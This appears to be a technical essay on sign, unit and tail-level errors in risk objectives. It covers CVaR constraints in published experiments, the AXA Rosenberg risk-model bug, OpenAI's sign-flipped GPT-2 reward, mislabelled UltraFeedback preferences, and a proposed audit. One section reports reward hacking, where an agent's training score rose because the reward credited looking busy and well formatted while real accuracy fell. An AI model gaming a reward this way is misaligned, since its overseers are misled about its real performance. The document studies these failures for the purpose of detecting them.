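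A footnote in the experiments section makes the notation consistent again by writing the chance constraint as $P(\text{cost} \ge \beta) \le 1-\alpha$. The first experiment uses this version, with a confidence level of 0.95 and a cost limit of 3. In it, a buyer watches a price that rises or falls at random and decides when to buy.

The results of this experiment fit a CVaR taken over the worst 5% of costs. With no constraint, the average cost was 1.177, VaR was 4.005 and CVaR was 4.464. A VaR so far above the average can only be a high percentile of the costs. With the CVaR constraint, the same type of algorithm had an average cost of 1.997 and a CVaR of 2.000, so the buyer paid more on average to avoid the expensive cases.

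Following the misleading sentence would have removed this protection. Costs in the experiment are never negative, so the worst 95% of the unconstrained results average at most 1.177/0.95, or about 1.24. That is far below 3, so the unconstrained buyer would have met the limit.

### Results that do not match their constraint

The second experiment in the same paper chooses advertisements for visitors to a website. The return is the discounted number of clicks from one visitor over 15 steps, so higher is better. The paper now gives the confidence level as 0.05 and writes the constraint as

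$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-\alpha}(-R) \le -0.12$$

The conversion is correct. With $1-\alpha = 0.95$ and the sign of the return flipped, the constraint requires the worst 5% of returns to average at least 0.12. But the published results do not fit this constraint.

| Method | Average return | Reported CVaR | Reported VaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 0.396 | 0.037 | 1.000 |
| Policy gradient with CVaR constraint | 0.287 | 0.126 | 1.795 |
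| Actor-critic | 0.581 | 0 | 0 |
| Actor-critic with CVaR constraint | 0.253 | 0.137 | 1.890 |

If VaR marked the start of the worst 5%, at least 95% of visitors in the second row would have a return of 1.795 or more. The average return would be at least 1.7, but it is 0.287. The first and fourth rows contradict this reading in the same way.

Counting clicks leads to the same conclusion. Each step reduces the value of a click by 2%, so even a click at the end is worth about 0.74. An average return of 0.287 therefore means that at most 39% of visitors click. The worst 5% never click, so their average return is 0 rather than 0.126. The same reasoning gives 0 for every method in the table.

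All four rows fit a different reading, in which VaR is the 95th percentile of the returns and CVaR is the average of the lowest 95%. In the second row, the lowest 95% contribute 0.95 × 0.126 = 0.12 to the average return. The best 5% must contribute the other 0.167, so they average about 3.3 discounted clicks. That is above the reported VaR of 1.795, as this reading requires.

This looks like a level error that affected the published numbers. The error was probably present in training as well as evaluation. The two constrained methods have reported CVaRs of 0.126 and 0.137, just above the required 0.12, as one would expect if the algorithm constrained the same quantity that was reported. Only the code could confirm that it did.

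The misread constraint still had an effect, because a few visitors produced most of the clicks. The unconstrained actor-critic method got all of its average return of 0.581 from the best 5% of visitors. The constrained methods could raise the average of the other 95% only by getting clicks from more visitors. Their reported reward distributions therefore look less extreme, as expected from a risk-averse method. Chow and colleagues say their algorithms kept worst-case revenue above the company's target, but on this analysis no method in the table did so for the worst 5% of visitors.

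### A proof with two slips that cancel

*RACER*, Stachowicz and Levine's paper on their small off-road car, has two problems with signs and tails in addition to its two readings of α.

*RACER* starts with a low limit on the car's speed and raises it as the system becomes more certain that higher speeds are safe. The paper defines a loss equal to minus the CVaR of the return, then gives a rule that adjusts the limit to maximise this loss. Taken literally, the rule would move the limit in whichever direction makes the worst outcomes worse.

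The program almost certainly minimised the loss. In simulation on flat ground, the car failed an average of 69 times during training with the adjustable limit and 108 times without it. On bumpy ground, it failed 100 times with the limit and 152 times without. A reversed rule would be unlikely to reduce failures by a third. Readers can also check the sign directly in the paper's reference implementation.

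The other problem is in a proof. *RACER* trains several critics, networks that each predict the distribution of returns, and pools their predictions by giving each critic an equal share of the probability. According to the paper's first theorem, the CVaR of the pool is never higher than the average of the critics' separate CVaRs. This matters for safety because disagreement between critics then lowers an action's score, so the car avoids unfamiliar situations.

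The theorem is true for the worst tail of returns. Suppose one critic predicts a certain return of 0 and another a certain return of 10. Their CVaRs are 0 and 10, which average 5. The pool gives 0 or 10 with equal probability, so its worst half averages 0, which is lower than 5.

But the proof in the appendix starts from this expression:

$$\inf_a \left\{ a + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,E[\max(0,\,Z-a)] \right\}$$

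This is Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for losses, so when applied to a return, it averages the best outcomes. The best half of the pool averages 10, which is higher than 5, so the theorem is false for the quantity in the proof.

A second mistake in the proof cancels the first, so the theorem that supports the car's cautious behavior is still correct. The proof replaces the pool with a weighted sum of the two returns, which in the example is always 5 instead of either 0 or 10. For weighted sums, the inequality does hold in the upper tail.

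The formula is not safe to reuse. If a programmer took it as the definition of CVaR and trained an agent to maximise it, the training would reward disagreement between critics, and the car would learn to drive into the situations where its value estimates are least certain.

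## Documented failures in trained and deployed systems

There is no first-hand public account of a deployed system failing because someone misread a CVaR level. The nearest case is the advertising experiment in the previous section, whose published figures appear to result from a level error, but that was research, not a deployed system. None of the incidents below comes from the issue tracker of a portfolio or safe-learning library. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that such failures are rare, because the people running an affected system may never notice a level error.

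The failures documented first-hand come from closely related mistakes. The most expensive was a unit mismatch that removed most of an investment model's protection against one kind of risk for more than two years.

### Decimals read as percentages at AXA Rosenberg

AXA Rosenberg was an investment group whose computer model chose shares for clients with little human involvement. In 2011 it settled a case with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) without admitting or denying the findings in the SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011).

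The model had three parts. The first rated companies on their earnings and valuation. The second, the risk model, estimated risks specific to one company and "common factor" risks, which affect many shares at once, such as heavy exposure to one industry or country. The third, an optimiser, weighed the ratings against the risks and recommended a portfolio.

In April 2007 the group began using a new version of the risk model. Two programmers had written the code that connected it to the optimiser. Some components of the risk model reported decimals and others reported percentages, but the code did not convert the decimals to percentages. A risk of 5% could therefore reach the optimiser as 0.05 from one component and as 5 from another. In *Quantitative Investment Models, Errors, and the Federal Securities Laws*, the lawyer Pittman (2017) writes that some factors apparently received 1/100 of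 their intended weight.

An invented example shows how this changes a decision. Suppose the optimiser scores a portfolio by subtracting two risk penalties from its expected return:

| Portfolio | Expected return | Company-specific penalty | Common-factor penalty | Intended score | Score with factor penalty at 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread across industries | 7 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4.99 |
| Concentrated in one industry | 8 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5.97 |

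The missing conversion makes the optimiser choose the concentrated portfolio instead of the spread one it chooses with the correct units. The SEC does not give the real optimiser's formula, but if that optimiser squared the figures to obtain a variance, as portfolio optimisers commonly do, the weight would have fallen to 1/10,000.

This was a scale mismatch, not a tail or sign error, and the optimiser still avoided company-specific risk. But the effect is close to that of a level error at a tail mass of 0.01, which divides the risk penalty by 99 for a symmetric distribution.

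The group tested the new risk model and ran simulations before releasing it, but the simulations did not reveal the error, and nobody independently checked the two programmers' code. In June 2009, about 26 months after release, an employee working on the next version compared it with the existing model, got unexpected results, and traced them to the missing conversion.

By then clients had been complaining that their portfolios performed badly and were too concentrated in certain industries. In response, a team in London had been testing the model since at least the beginning of 2009, months before anyone found the cause.

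The employee reported the error and argued for fixing it immediately. A senior official, whom the SEC later identified as the group's co-founder Barr Rosenberg, told the staff to keep quiet and wait for the next version of the model. In early September, as the London team came close to finding the error, some of the staff admitted to it. The investment committee approved the correction later that month, although some members didn't know they were approving a bug fix. The group corrected its US portfolios in September 2009 and the rest by early November. Its global chief executive learned of the error in late November, and clients on 15 April 2010.

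During the months of concealment, the firms blamed market volatility for the poor results. In August 2009 they also told a mutual fund client that the common-factor part of the risk model was working.

### How much damage the AXA error did

The SEC puts the losses at $216,806,864 across 608 of the group's 1,421 client portfolios, or about $357,000 per affected portfolio. To produce this figure, the consultancy Cornerstone Research estimated how much extra exposure to the common factors the error might have caused in each account each month. It then estimated the effect of that exposure on the account's return, applied it to the money invested, and assumed that each month's difference stayed invested until the error period ended. The total is therefore measured against an estimate of what clients would have had under a correct model, and it depends on how the affected factors performed between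 2007 and 2009.

Pittman, who discloses that he has represented the firm, questions how significant the error was. He cites an estimate that the losses were only 0.22% of assets and notes that more than half of the portfolios were unharmed or benefited. He also notes that the error period overlapped with the global financial crisis, when many quantitative managers did badly without any known bug. One study he cites found that three quarters of quantitative managers trailed their peers from mid-2007 to 2010.

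The 22-basis-point figure understates the harm to affected clients. Pittman gives the group's assets as $70–100 billion, and the $217 million loss is 22 basis points of $100 billion but 31 of $70 billion. Both percentages also average the loss over every portfolio, including the 813 that lost nothing through the error.

His point about the crisis counts more against the complaints than against the loss estimate. Clients might have been just as unhappy with a correct model, but Cornerstone tried to measure only the effect of the extra factor exposure, not all the underperformance. A stronger objection is that Cornerstone does not appear to have subtracted the losses that the error avoided. If it didn't, $217 million is the total for the accounts that lost money, and the net effect across all clients was smaller.

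Neither figure measures how much protection was missing. A portfolio overexposed to an industry makes money when that industry does well, so an account could gain from the error while running a risk its owner had paid the firm to control.

### OpenAI's reversed reward

Because of a sign error, OpenAI trained a language model in 2019 to write the text that people had rated worst. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) describes the incident. OpenAI was training GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. Human labellers picked the best of four continuations, and a second network, the reward model, learned from these choices to score new ones. Training then adjusted GPT-2 to earn high scores.

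A model that only chases scores soon stops writing proper sentences, so the researchers also penalised it for drifting away from the original GPT-2. For a passage $x$ and a continuation $y$, training maximised

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ is the probability under the model in training, and $\rho$ is the probability under the original model. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The β in this formula is the penalty's weight and is unrelated to the β of entropic risk.

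While reorganising the code, somebody introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. On its own, a minus sign in front of the whole of $R$ would have given

$$-r(x,y) + \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

The model would then have sought low scores and also earned a bonus for moving away from normal English. That would usually produce gibberish, which anyone would recognise as a fault. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. The account makes sense if the penalty changed sign twice, and so ended up correct, while the score changed sign once:

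$$-r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

The part of the objective that kept the text fluent worked as designed, while the part that defined good text ran backwards.

Labellers had instructions to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, even if its tone was cheerful, so such text counted as the worst. The model quickly learned to write only explicit text, even when continuing an innocent passage.

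Such text need not have been common in the original model's output. Ziegler and colleagues note that the best policy under the correct objective multiplies each continuation's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. With the faulty objective, the multiplier becomes $e^{-r/\beta}$. The table applies both multipliers to invented probabilities and scores, with β = 0.4.

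| Kind of continuation | Original share | Score $r$ | Share after correct training | Share after faulty training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 20% | 2 | 97.4% | Under 0.01% |
| Neutral | 79.9% | 0 | 2.6% | 3.5% |
| Explicit | 0.1% | −4 | Almost 0 | 96.5% |

The real penalty allowed even larger shifts. For the sentiment task, the researchers adjusted β during training to hold the KL divergence at 10 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If the original model writes some kind of text with probability $p$, a model that writes only that kind, in the same relative proportions, has a divergence of $-\log p$. A divergence of 10 nats therefore allows a model to write only text that the original produced about once in 22,000 samples. The faulty run may have used a different setting, but a penalty of this size would not have prevented the failure.

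The error lasted for one training run. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the result only after it had finished. The labellers probably knew earlier. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that labels for newly generated text typically came back within about 30 minutes, so people were likely reading the explicit output while the run continued, but they had no way to stop it. Both accounts suggest something like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on a production line halt it.

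Careful labelling could not have corrected the error and may have made it worse. In runs that collected labels continuously, the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times. If the faulty run was one of these, each round of honest labels gave the optimiser a more accurate guide to what people disliked.

The objective was an average, so it had no risk parameter. This sign error makes a system choose Dud in the earlier four-option example. The run was an experiment and reached no users.

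### Low ratings stored as high ones

A fault in the UltraFeedback dataset reached a released model. UltraFeedback contains about 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from various language models and scores from GPT-4. Developers use it for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to be more likely to give the "chosen" answer in each pair and less likely to give the "rejected" one.

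In November 2023 Argilla, a company that makes data-annotation software, sorted the chosen answers by score and read some of the highest-scoring ones. Many had the maximum score of 10 but a harshly negative written critique from GPT-4. An Argilla developer, dvsrepo (2023), reported in a public bug report, *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score*, that answers with the lowest scores, 1 or less, had ended up with high scores such as 10, 8.0 or 7.5.

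The bug report does not identify the faulty code, but the scores suggest another scale mismatch. A program that treated every score of 1 or less as a fraction of the maximum and multiplied it by ten would turn 1 into 10, 0.8 into 8.0 and 0.75 into 7.5. dvsrepo's proposed fix, dividing the affected scores by ten, fits this explanation. Scores from 2 to 10 would have stayed correct, so only the worst answers would have received high scores by mistake.

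The next step in preparing the data turned false scores into reversed training examples. According to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), the version of the data used to train the open model Zephyr-7B-β labels the highest-scored of the four answers as chosen and a random one of the other three as rejected. Suppose the true scores are 8, 7, 6 and 1, and an error changes the 1 to a 10. The worst answer is then labeled as chosen, and the rejected answer is always a better one. DPO trains the model to prefer the worse answer, which is a sign error for that example.

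Argilla narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples, or 3% of the prompts, by running the critiques through a sentiment classifier and looking for answers with high scores but negative critiques. The classifier also made mistakes, such as giving a 99% positive rating to a critique that said the answer contained no output.

The developers also measured the correlation between the scores and the tone of the critiques. Among answers scoring 5 or more, which covered nearly the whole dataset, it was 0.35, so higher scores went with kinder critiques, as they should. Among the roughly 10,000 answers scoring 9 or more, it was −0.60. A check on the whole dataset would not have revealed this reversal, which affected only the top of the range.

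The effect on Zephyr is hard to establish. Argilla trained its own model, Notus, with the same recipe but different preference data, which replaced the faulty overall score with the average of GPT-4's separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. On AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark, Notus won 91.4% of its comparisons and Zephyr won 90.6%. On another benchmark, MT-Bench, Notus scored slightly lower than Zephyr (7.30 to 7.34).

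These differences are small and cannot be attributed to the bug. According to Argilla's *Model Card for Notus 7B v1*, the new scoring changed the chosen answer in about half of cases, far more than the 3% with false scores. A fair test would have been to correct only the false scores and retrain Zephyr. The evidence shows at most that a public model was trained on some reversed preferences and still performed normally on the usual benchmarks.

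### When a swapped label is not a convention error

Argilla also rechecked Intel's Orca pairs, a preference dataset. Argilla reports that an AI judge ranked about 7,000 of the 12,859 pairs in the original order, rated about 4,000 as ties, and ranked the rejected answer higher in about 2,000. Those reversals make up roughly 16% of the dataset, five times the share of false scores in UltraFeedback.

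The only evidence of error in the 2,000 Orca pairs is that a second judge disagreed, so they should not be counted as 2,000 sign errors. In UltraFeedback, by contrast, the scores contradicted the critiques that GPT-4 had written alongside them, so something must have gone wrong between the two. Argilla later trained a model on a filtered set of 5,922 Orca pairs, but the filter also removed ties, low-scoring answers and questions that appeared in a mathematics benchmark's training data, so the model's results do not isolate the effect of the swapped pairs.

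Judges often disagree with preference labels for ordinary reasons. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that an independent reward model disagreed with the order of many pairs in several open datasets. For UltraFeedback, it offers two such reasons: GPT-4 often gave both answers in a pair the same score, and the dataset's creators' own reward model was only 66–71% accurate. A judge with that accuracy would contradict about a third of the labels even if no program had reversed any of them.

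Some disagreements over labels come from a difference in values. UltraFeedback rates answers on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, and the DPO version reduces these ratings to one label. *Helpful or Safe?* points out that when helpfulness conflicts with safety, the label has to favour one of them. A developer who wanted the other would mistake the dataset makers' choice for a reversed label.

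### Recent training failures with similar symptoms

A reward that rises while real performance falls can look like a sign error, but it often has another cause. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a first-hand log of failures in training a language-model agent, describes a run in which the training score reached about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The developers doubled the maximum output length, and the collapse came back. They eventually traced it to the reward, which had the correct sign but measured quality poorly, giving credit for looking busy, well formatted and grounded in sources.

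This failure, usually called reward hacking, may still involve sign errors on individual answers. Training reinforces an answer in proportion to its advantage, so a reward model that slightly overrates a poor answer can turn a slightly negative advantage positive and make that answer more likely. Ono, Ackermann and Nishimori (2026) assume in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this often causes reward hacking. Their method calculates the smallest change in the reward model that would flip each advantage's sign, and gives less weight to answers for which that change is small. It beat the alternatives in most of their tests on summarisation and instruction-following.

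The improvement is consistent with their assumption but does not prove it, since giving less weight to doubtful answers could help for other reasons. Even if the assumption is correct, these flips come from errors in a learned model and not from two people using different conventions, so correcting a minus sign in the code would not remove them.

### Deliberate inversion

In 2022, researchers at a drug-discovery software company reported in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that they had deliberately reversed the sign of one of their system's objectives to see how easily someone could misuse it. The system normally proposed molecules with high predicted biological activity and low predicted toxicity. For the test, they still rewarded activity but rewarded predicted toxicity instead of penalizing it. Within six hours, the system had proposed one of the most potent known chemical weapons, along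 with many other molecules that it predicted to be even more toxic.

As in the OpenAI incident, one term of the objective was reversed while another kept the output well formed, as fluent text in that case and as biologically active molecules in this one. The optimiser found harmful results as effectively as it had found useful ones. But the chemists knew which sign they had changed and what it would do, so the study should not be counted as a convention error, which requires someone to misread the sign. It is evidence about misuse and about how much damage one reversed term can do.

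## How often it happens and why counts run low

No one appears to have published a count of how many programs or papers that use CVaR, entropic risk or a similar measure have the level or the sign wrong. The cases in the last two sections came from searches for errors, so they can't be used to estimate a rate. The nearest measured rates are for other faults, and several of the studies that measured them would have excluded convention errors.

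### Faults in reinforcement learning programs

Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *μPRL*, studied the mistakes people make when using existing reinforcement learning software. They analysed 2,787 items from GitHub and programmers' question-and-answer sites, and sorted the real faults into 48 types. Several types concern the reward, such as rewards that arrive too rarely or have the wrong scale, but none is a reversed sign or a misread risk level. Earlier, Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues (2021), in *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs*, found 27 faults of 11 types in 761 posts and issues, none of them a sign or risk-level error.

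These zeros are weak evidence that such errors are rare. The software in both studies mostly trains agents to maximise average return, so few of the programmers had a risk level to misread. Both studies also relied on somebody noticing a problem and writing about it. Nikanjam and colleagues removed common programming errors from their data, which would probably include a stray minus sign.

*From RL Papers to Framework Code* (2026) covers more recent software. It screened 7,075 issues and discussions in seven training frameworks for keywords linked to thirteen known training failures. Of the 648 matches, only 48 reported a failure that the user had seen in a run, and 23 of those described a collapse or divergence without naming a cause. The search could only find failures with visible symptoms, such as a reward that drops to zero, and a misread risk level may have no visible symptoms.

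### Silent bugs in machine-learning frameworks

In *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks*, Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021) searched 1,168 closed bug reports about Keras, a popular interface for building neural networks, for silent bugs. They found 77 reproducible ones, or 6.6% of the reports. Of these, 23 were wrong calculations and 16 (20.8%) were "wrong parameter setting".

The parameter category covers parameters that the framework mishandled, which is different from a level error. In one example, a user who understood the learning rate set it to zero, and the software kept training anyway. Tambon and colleagues counted only faults in the framework, so they would have excluded a report if the user had misunderstood what a parameter meant. Many level errors are misunderstandings of that kind.

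Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, studied the PyTorch compiler, which rewrites neural networks to run faster. From 2,542 reports, they confirmed 116 bugs that silently changed a model's output. Of 296 high-priority PyTorch reports, 57 (19%) concerned wrong outputs from this compiler, almost as many as concerned its crashes.

But these bugs came from how the compiler handled operations and memory, not from a disagreement about what a number means. They are also easier to confirm, because a user who suspects the compiler can run the same model without it and compare the outputs. A program with a misread risk level usually has no second version that reads the level correctly.

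Framework studies may also miss convention errors because each team tends to write its own risk objective, usually in the code around the model. *torchtest2* (2026), which presents a tool for checking models before training, reviewed 28 reproduced PyTorch bugs from an earlier dataset. Thirteen raised an exception, six were really questions, and nine were silent. A tool that checks only the model could not catch six of the nine silent bugs, because they were in code such as the training loop or the data handling. The same was true of 15 of the 18 silent training errors in another collection.

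### Papers compared with their code

In *SciCoQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) collected cases where a paper describes one method and its code implements another. They searched 10,636 GitHub issues and 171 reports of attempts to reproduce a paper. Language models picked out candidates, which people then checked. They found 92 mismatches in 72 papers, and 24% of the mismatches concerned the loss function, the quantity that training minimises.

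A sign error in an objective would fall into that 24%, but so would a missing term or a different distance measure, and the dataset does not separate them. The dataset also leaves out plain bugs and wrong default settings that a user can override. The exclusion for default settings would probably rule out a case where the paper calls for a tail mass of 0.05 and the code defaults to 0.95.

The collection also shows that public reports miss many mismatches. For 20 of the papers, Baumgärtner and Gurevych added mismatches that AI models had found and people had confirmed. The total came to 129, or more than six per paper, compared with 1.3 per paper in the original collection. The 20 papers were not a random sample, so six per paper is not a general rate.

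In *ReproBridge*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) had people try to reproduce 1,463 results from 36 machine-learning papers. In 183 cases (12.5%), the experiment ran but its numbers were incompatible with the published ones. Convention errors could affect more than 12.5% of results, because if the released code misreads a risk level, every rerun will repeat the mistake and produce the published numbers. The result would then be counted among the 70.3% that people reproduced successfully, unless somebody noticed that the code contradicted the paper.

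*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) is the best source on errors in printed formulas. The researchers used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in 2,500 papers from two leading AI conferences and a journal. It flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, about 2.5 of them (54%) in mathematics or formulas. In a smaller sample, human reviewers confirmed 263 of 316 flagged mistakes. GPT-5 also found 60% of the 90 mistakes that the researchers planted.

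Wrong formulas are therefore common in published AI research, and unsurprisingly some involve CVaR. But the category includes everything from typos to invalid proofs, and the study did not examine code. It does not estimate how many formulas have a wrong sign or level, or how many programs share the mistake.

### A closer comparison from medicine

Medical researchers have counted cases of an error that more closely resembles a level error, confusing standard deviations with standard errors. A standard deviation measures how much individual patients differ, while a standard error measures the uncertainty of their average and is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ patients. Someone combining several trials can copy the number correctly from a paper but mistake which of the two it is.

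*Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, a review of studies on these errors, describes a statistician's check of 42 systematic reviews. Half contained errors, and about 23% of the errors were misinterpretations, such as confusing standard errors with standard deviations. *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* examined 20 highly cited meta-analyses in sports science. Five contained a total of 22 unusually large effects, 13 of which arose because someone had used a standard error as a standard deviation.

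This suggests that misreadings can be frequent where two conventions exist side by side, even in specialists' published work. The medical error rate does not apply to risk parameters, because the medical error is much easier to see. With 25 patients, it makes an effect look five times too large, which stands out on a chart. A misread tail level moves the reported risk towards the average, so the result looks ordinary.

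### Why the errors stay hidden

A system without caution often earns more on average, as in the betting game and the simulated car trips described earlier, so the error can look like an improvement.

Even faults that damage the training data may not show up in the average. In *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, Gou and Lu (2026) corrupted the data passing between four simulated tasks and the program learning them by delaying, swapping or erasing observations, actions and rewards. When they corrupted up to a tenth of the values, a standard check on whether the return had risen enough caught at most 10% of faulty runs. Comparing the final return with those of ten clean runs caught at most 21% of faulty runs unless every value was corrupted.

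Ordinary variation between training runs explains much of this. On a simulated running robot, one corrupted value typically moved the final return by 85 points, while the standard deviation between clean runs was 146 points. Gou and Lu used only one training algorithm and did not test risk parameters, so their detection rates may not apply to level errors. But a level error that shifts the average return by a similar amount would be just as hard to detect.

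Checking the reported CVaR may not reveal an error, because training and reporting often call the same function and so share its mistakes. In the delivery robot example, training with a level error produces a policy that takes the fast route. The same function then gives that route a CVaR of 4.37, when the true value is −60. The wrong value looks plausible because it is slightly below the average reward of 5, as a CVaR of rewards should be.

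Gou and Lu found an extreme example of this when they replaced every reward with zero. In two of the tasks, zero is the best possible return, so the training log showed a perfect score. In one of those tasks, pendulum balancing, the trained controllers actually scored between −1,196 and −1,639. A separate log on the trainer's side showed none of the faults in the incoming data because it recorded the values after the corruption.

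Some errors also never reach a public record. *TTrace* notes that engineers fix most silent bugs during development, and only those that survive into released software tend to appear on an issue page. Companies have little reason to publish mistakes in private code, and at AXA Rosenberg a senior official told staff to keep quiet about one.

### How many episodes a test needs

A test shows the effect of a wrong risk attitude only if the rare outcome occurs during the test. If each episode independently has probability $p$ of a disaster, the chance of seeing at least one in $n$ episodes is $1-(1-p)^n$. Setting this to at least 95% gives

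$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For small $p$ this is close to $3/p$.

| Probability of disaster per episode | Episodes for a 95% chance of seeing one | Chance that 100 episodes contain none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 29 | 0.003% |
| 0.05 | 59 | 0.6% |
| 0.01 | 299 | 37% |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 90% |

A single crash doesn't prove an error, because a correctly configured system that crashes in 1% of episodes still has a 45% chance of crashing at least once in 59 episodes. To distinguish that system from one that crashes in 5% of episodes, testers need to compare crash rates, which takes more episodes than the table lists.

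### What mean-cost reporting hides

Many published results do not include tail measurements. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, for example, constrains CVaR during training but gives only the average cost per episode in its main benchmark results, so readers cannot tell from those averages whether the tail constraint worked.

Tetteh and Fleming's full results show how large the hidden tail can be. The results cover five standard algorithms, each designed to keep the average cost within a budget of 25 per episode, on three simulated tasks in which a robot must reach a goal or a button among hazards. As before, the tail cost is the average over the worst ten of 100 episodes.

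| Task | Algorithm | Training runs | Average cost | Average of worst 10% | Worst 10% as a multiple of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
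| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |

Every tail cost is at least 4.4 times the budget. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) has by far the lowest average cost of the five algorithms on PointGoal1 and is the only one whose average met the budget, but it ranks fourth on tail cost. It also did the task poorly, earning a return of only 2.9, compared with about 25 for the three algorithms above it in the table.

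The exact multiples are uncertain because each run's tail figure is based on ten episodes and the largest multiple comes from a single training run. But the same pattern appears in a later experiment with a pushing task. Two methods had average costs of 20 and 8, both within the budget, while their worst 10% of episodes averaged 204 and 76.

The gap can be even larger. If costs are never negative, a controller with an average cost of exactly 25 can have a worst 10% that averages as much as 250, by the bound used earlier.

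These results show the limits of methods that constrain an average. The algorithms did what their designers intended, so these are not convention errors. But a CVaR constraint with a level error is almost a constraint on the average, so a system with that error could have a tail like those in the table. Readers could not detect that tail from a paper that reported only average cost.

Measuring the tail does not always expose the error either. Tetteh and Fleming also trained simulated walking and running robots, first with a penalty on the worst quarter of predicted costs and then with a penalty on the average of all predicted costs. On two of the robots, both versions kept the worst 10% of episodes within the budget in every training run, and on one of them the version that used the average earned a higher return. A level error at 0.25 would penalise the worst three quarters, which lies between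 these two settings. It would probably have made no visible difference to safety on those robots, but the same code might fail on a harder task.

### An audit that would give a rate

A reliable estimate of how often these errors happen would need a random sample of work that uses risk parameters, whether or not anyone suspects an error. The sample could be drawn from all papers at chosen conferences, in chosen years, that set a CVaR level, an entropic risk parameter or a similar number. It should cover finance and control venues as well as machine learning ones, because their conventions differ.

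ReproBridge shows how quickly such a frame shrinks. Wang and colleagues began with 742 papers, of which 241 had code and were not purely theoretical. They sampled 50 of these and could use 36. An audit should report each of these steps, because papers without code can count toward a rate of printed errors but not toward a rate of code errors.

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026), a small audit of a different subject, suggests that a representative audit would need 50 to 100 papers, stratified by venue, and a second auditor. For convention errors, 100 papers would give only a rough estimate of the rate. If five had an error, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.6% to 11.3%. Narrowing the interval to about two percentage points either side of the estimate would take roughly 450 papers. Finding no errors in 59 papers would rule out only rates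 above about 5%, by the same arithmetic as for episodes.

Two people should independently read each paper and record its stated aim, such as protection against the worst 5% of costs, before looking at the code, so that the code does not influence their reading. They would then record the four choices behind the objective, including whether high values are good and whether the optimiser maximises or minimises.

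The auditors are likely to disagree about some papers, and the audit should publish those disagreements. In Thomas and colleagues' study, agreement between readers was 0.546 before they discussed their differences and 0.926 afterwards, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The audit's own figure for agreement before discussion would be informative, because a paper that two careful readers interpret differently will probably mislead some programmers. If a paper gives only "α = 0.05" and no description in words, the auditors should count it as undetermined rather than guess.

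The next step is to run the released code on a distribution with a known answer, using the level from the experiment's configuration. With the whole numbers from 1 to 20 and a level of 0.05, the four common conventions give four different results, so one call identifies which convention the function follows. The auditors would also need to check what the optimiser does with the result. Some of this work could be automated. *Beyond the Text* (2026) presents a tool that reads and runs the code behind AI-written papers, and its checks based on running the code were right for 90.6% of repositories.

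Comparing the formula and the code separately with the stated aim would keep print errors apart from code errors.

| Printed formula fits the stated aim | Code fits the stated aim | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No error |
| No | Yes | Print error, which can mislead anyone who copies the formula |
| Yes | No | Code error, which affects the published results |
| No | No | Both are wrong, and may agree with each other |

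The maze experiment described earlier probably belongs in the second row and the advertising experiment in the third. The last row is the reason to compare both the paper's formula and its code with the stated aim, since the two could match each other perfectly and still contradict it.

The audit also needs an estimate of how many errors it misses. One way to get this is to plant known errors in some of the papers and programs without telling the auditors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) did this with 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer found 71, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. Litvak had made the seven errors that every system missed by deleting information from the paper. A missing definition of α would be an error of that kind.

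Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, so they could make an audit look more thorough than it is. In Baumgärtner and Gurevych's tests, GPT-5 found 70% of the artificial mismatches, which it had generated itself, while no model found more than 46.7% of the real ones. Newer models would probably do better, but the gap is a reason to also test an audit on some real, confirmed errors.

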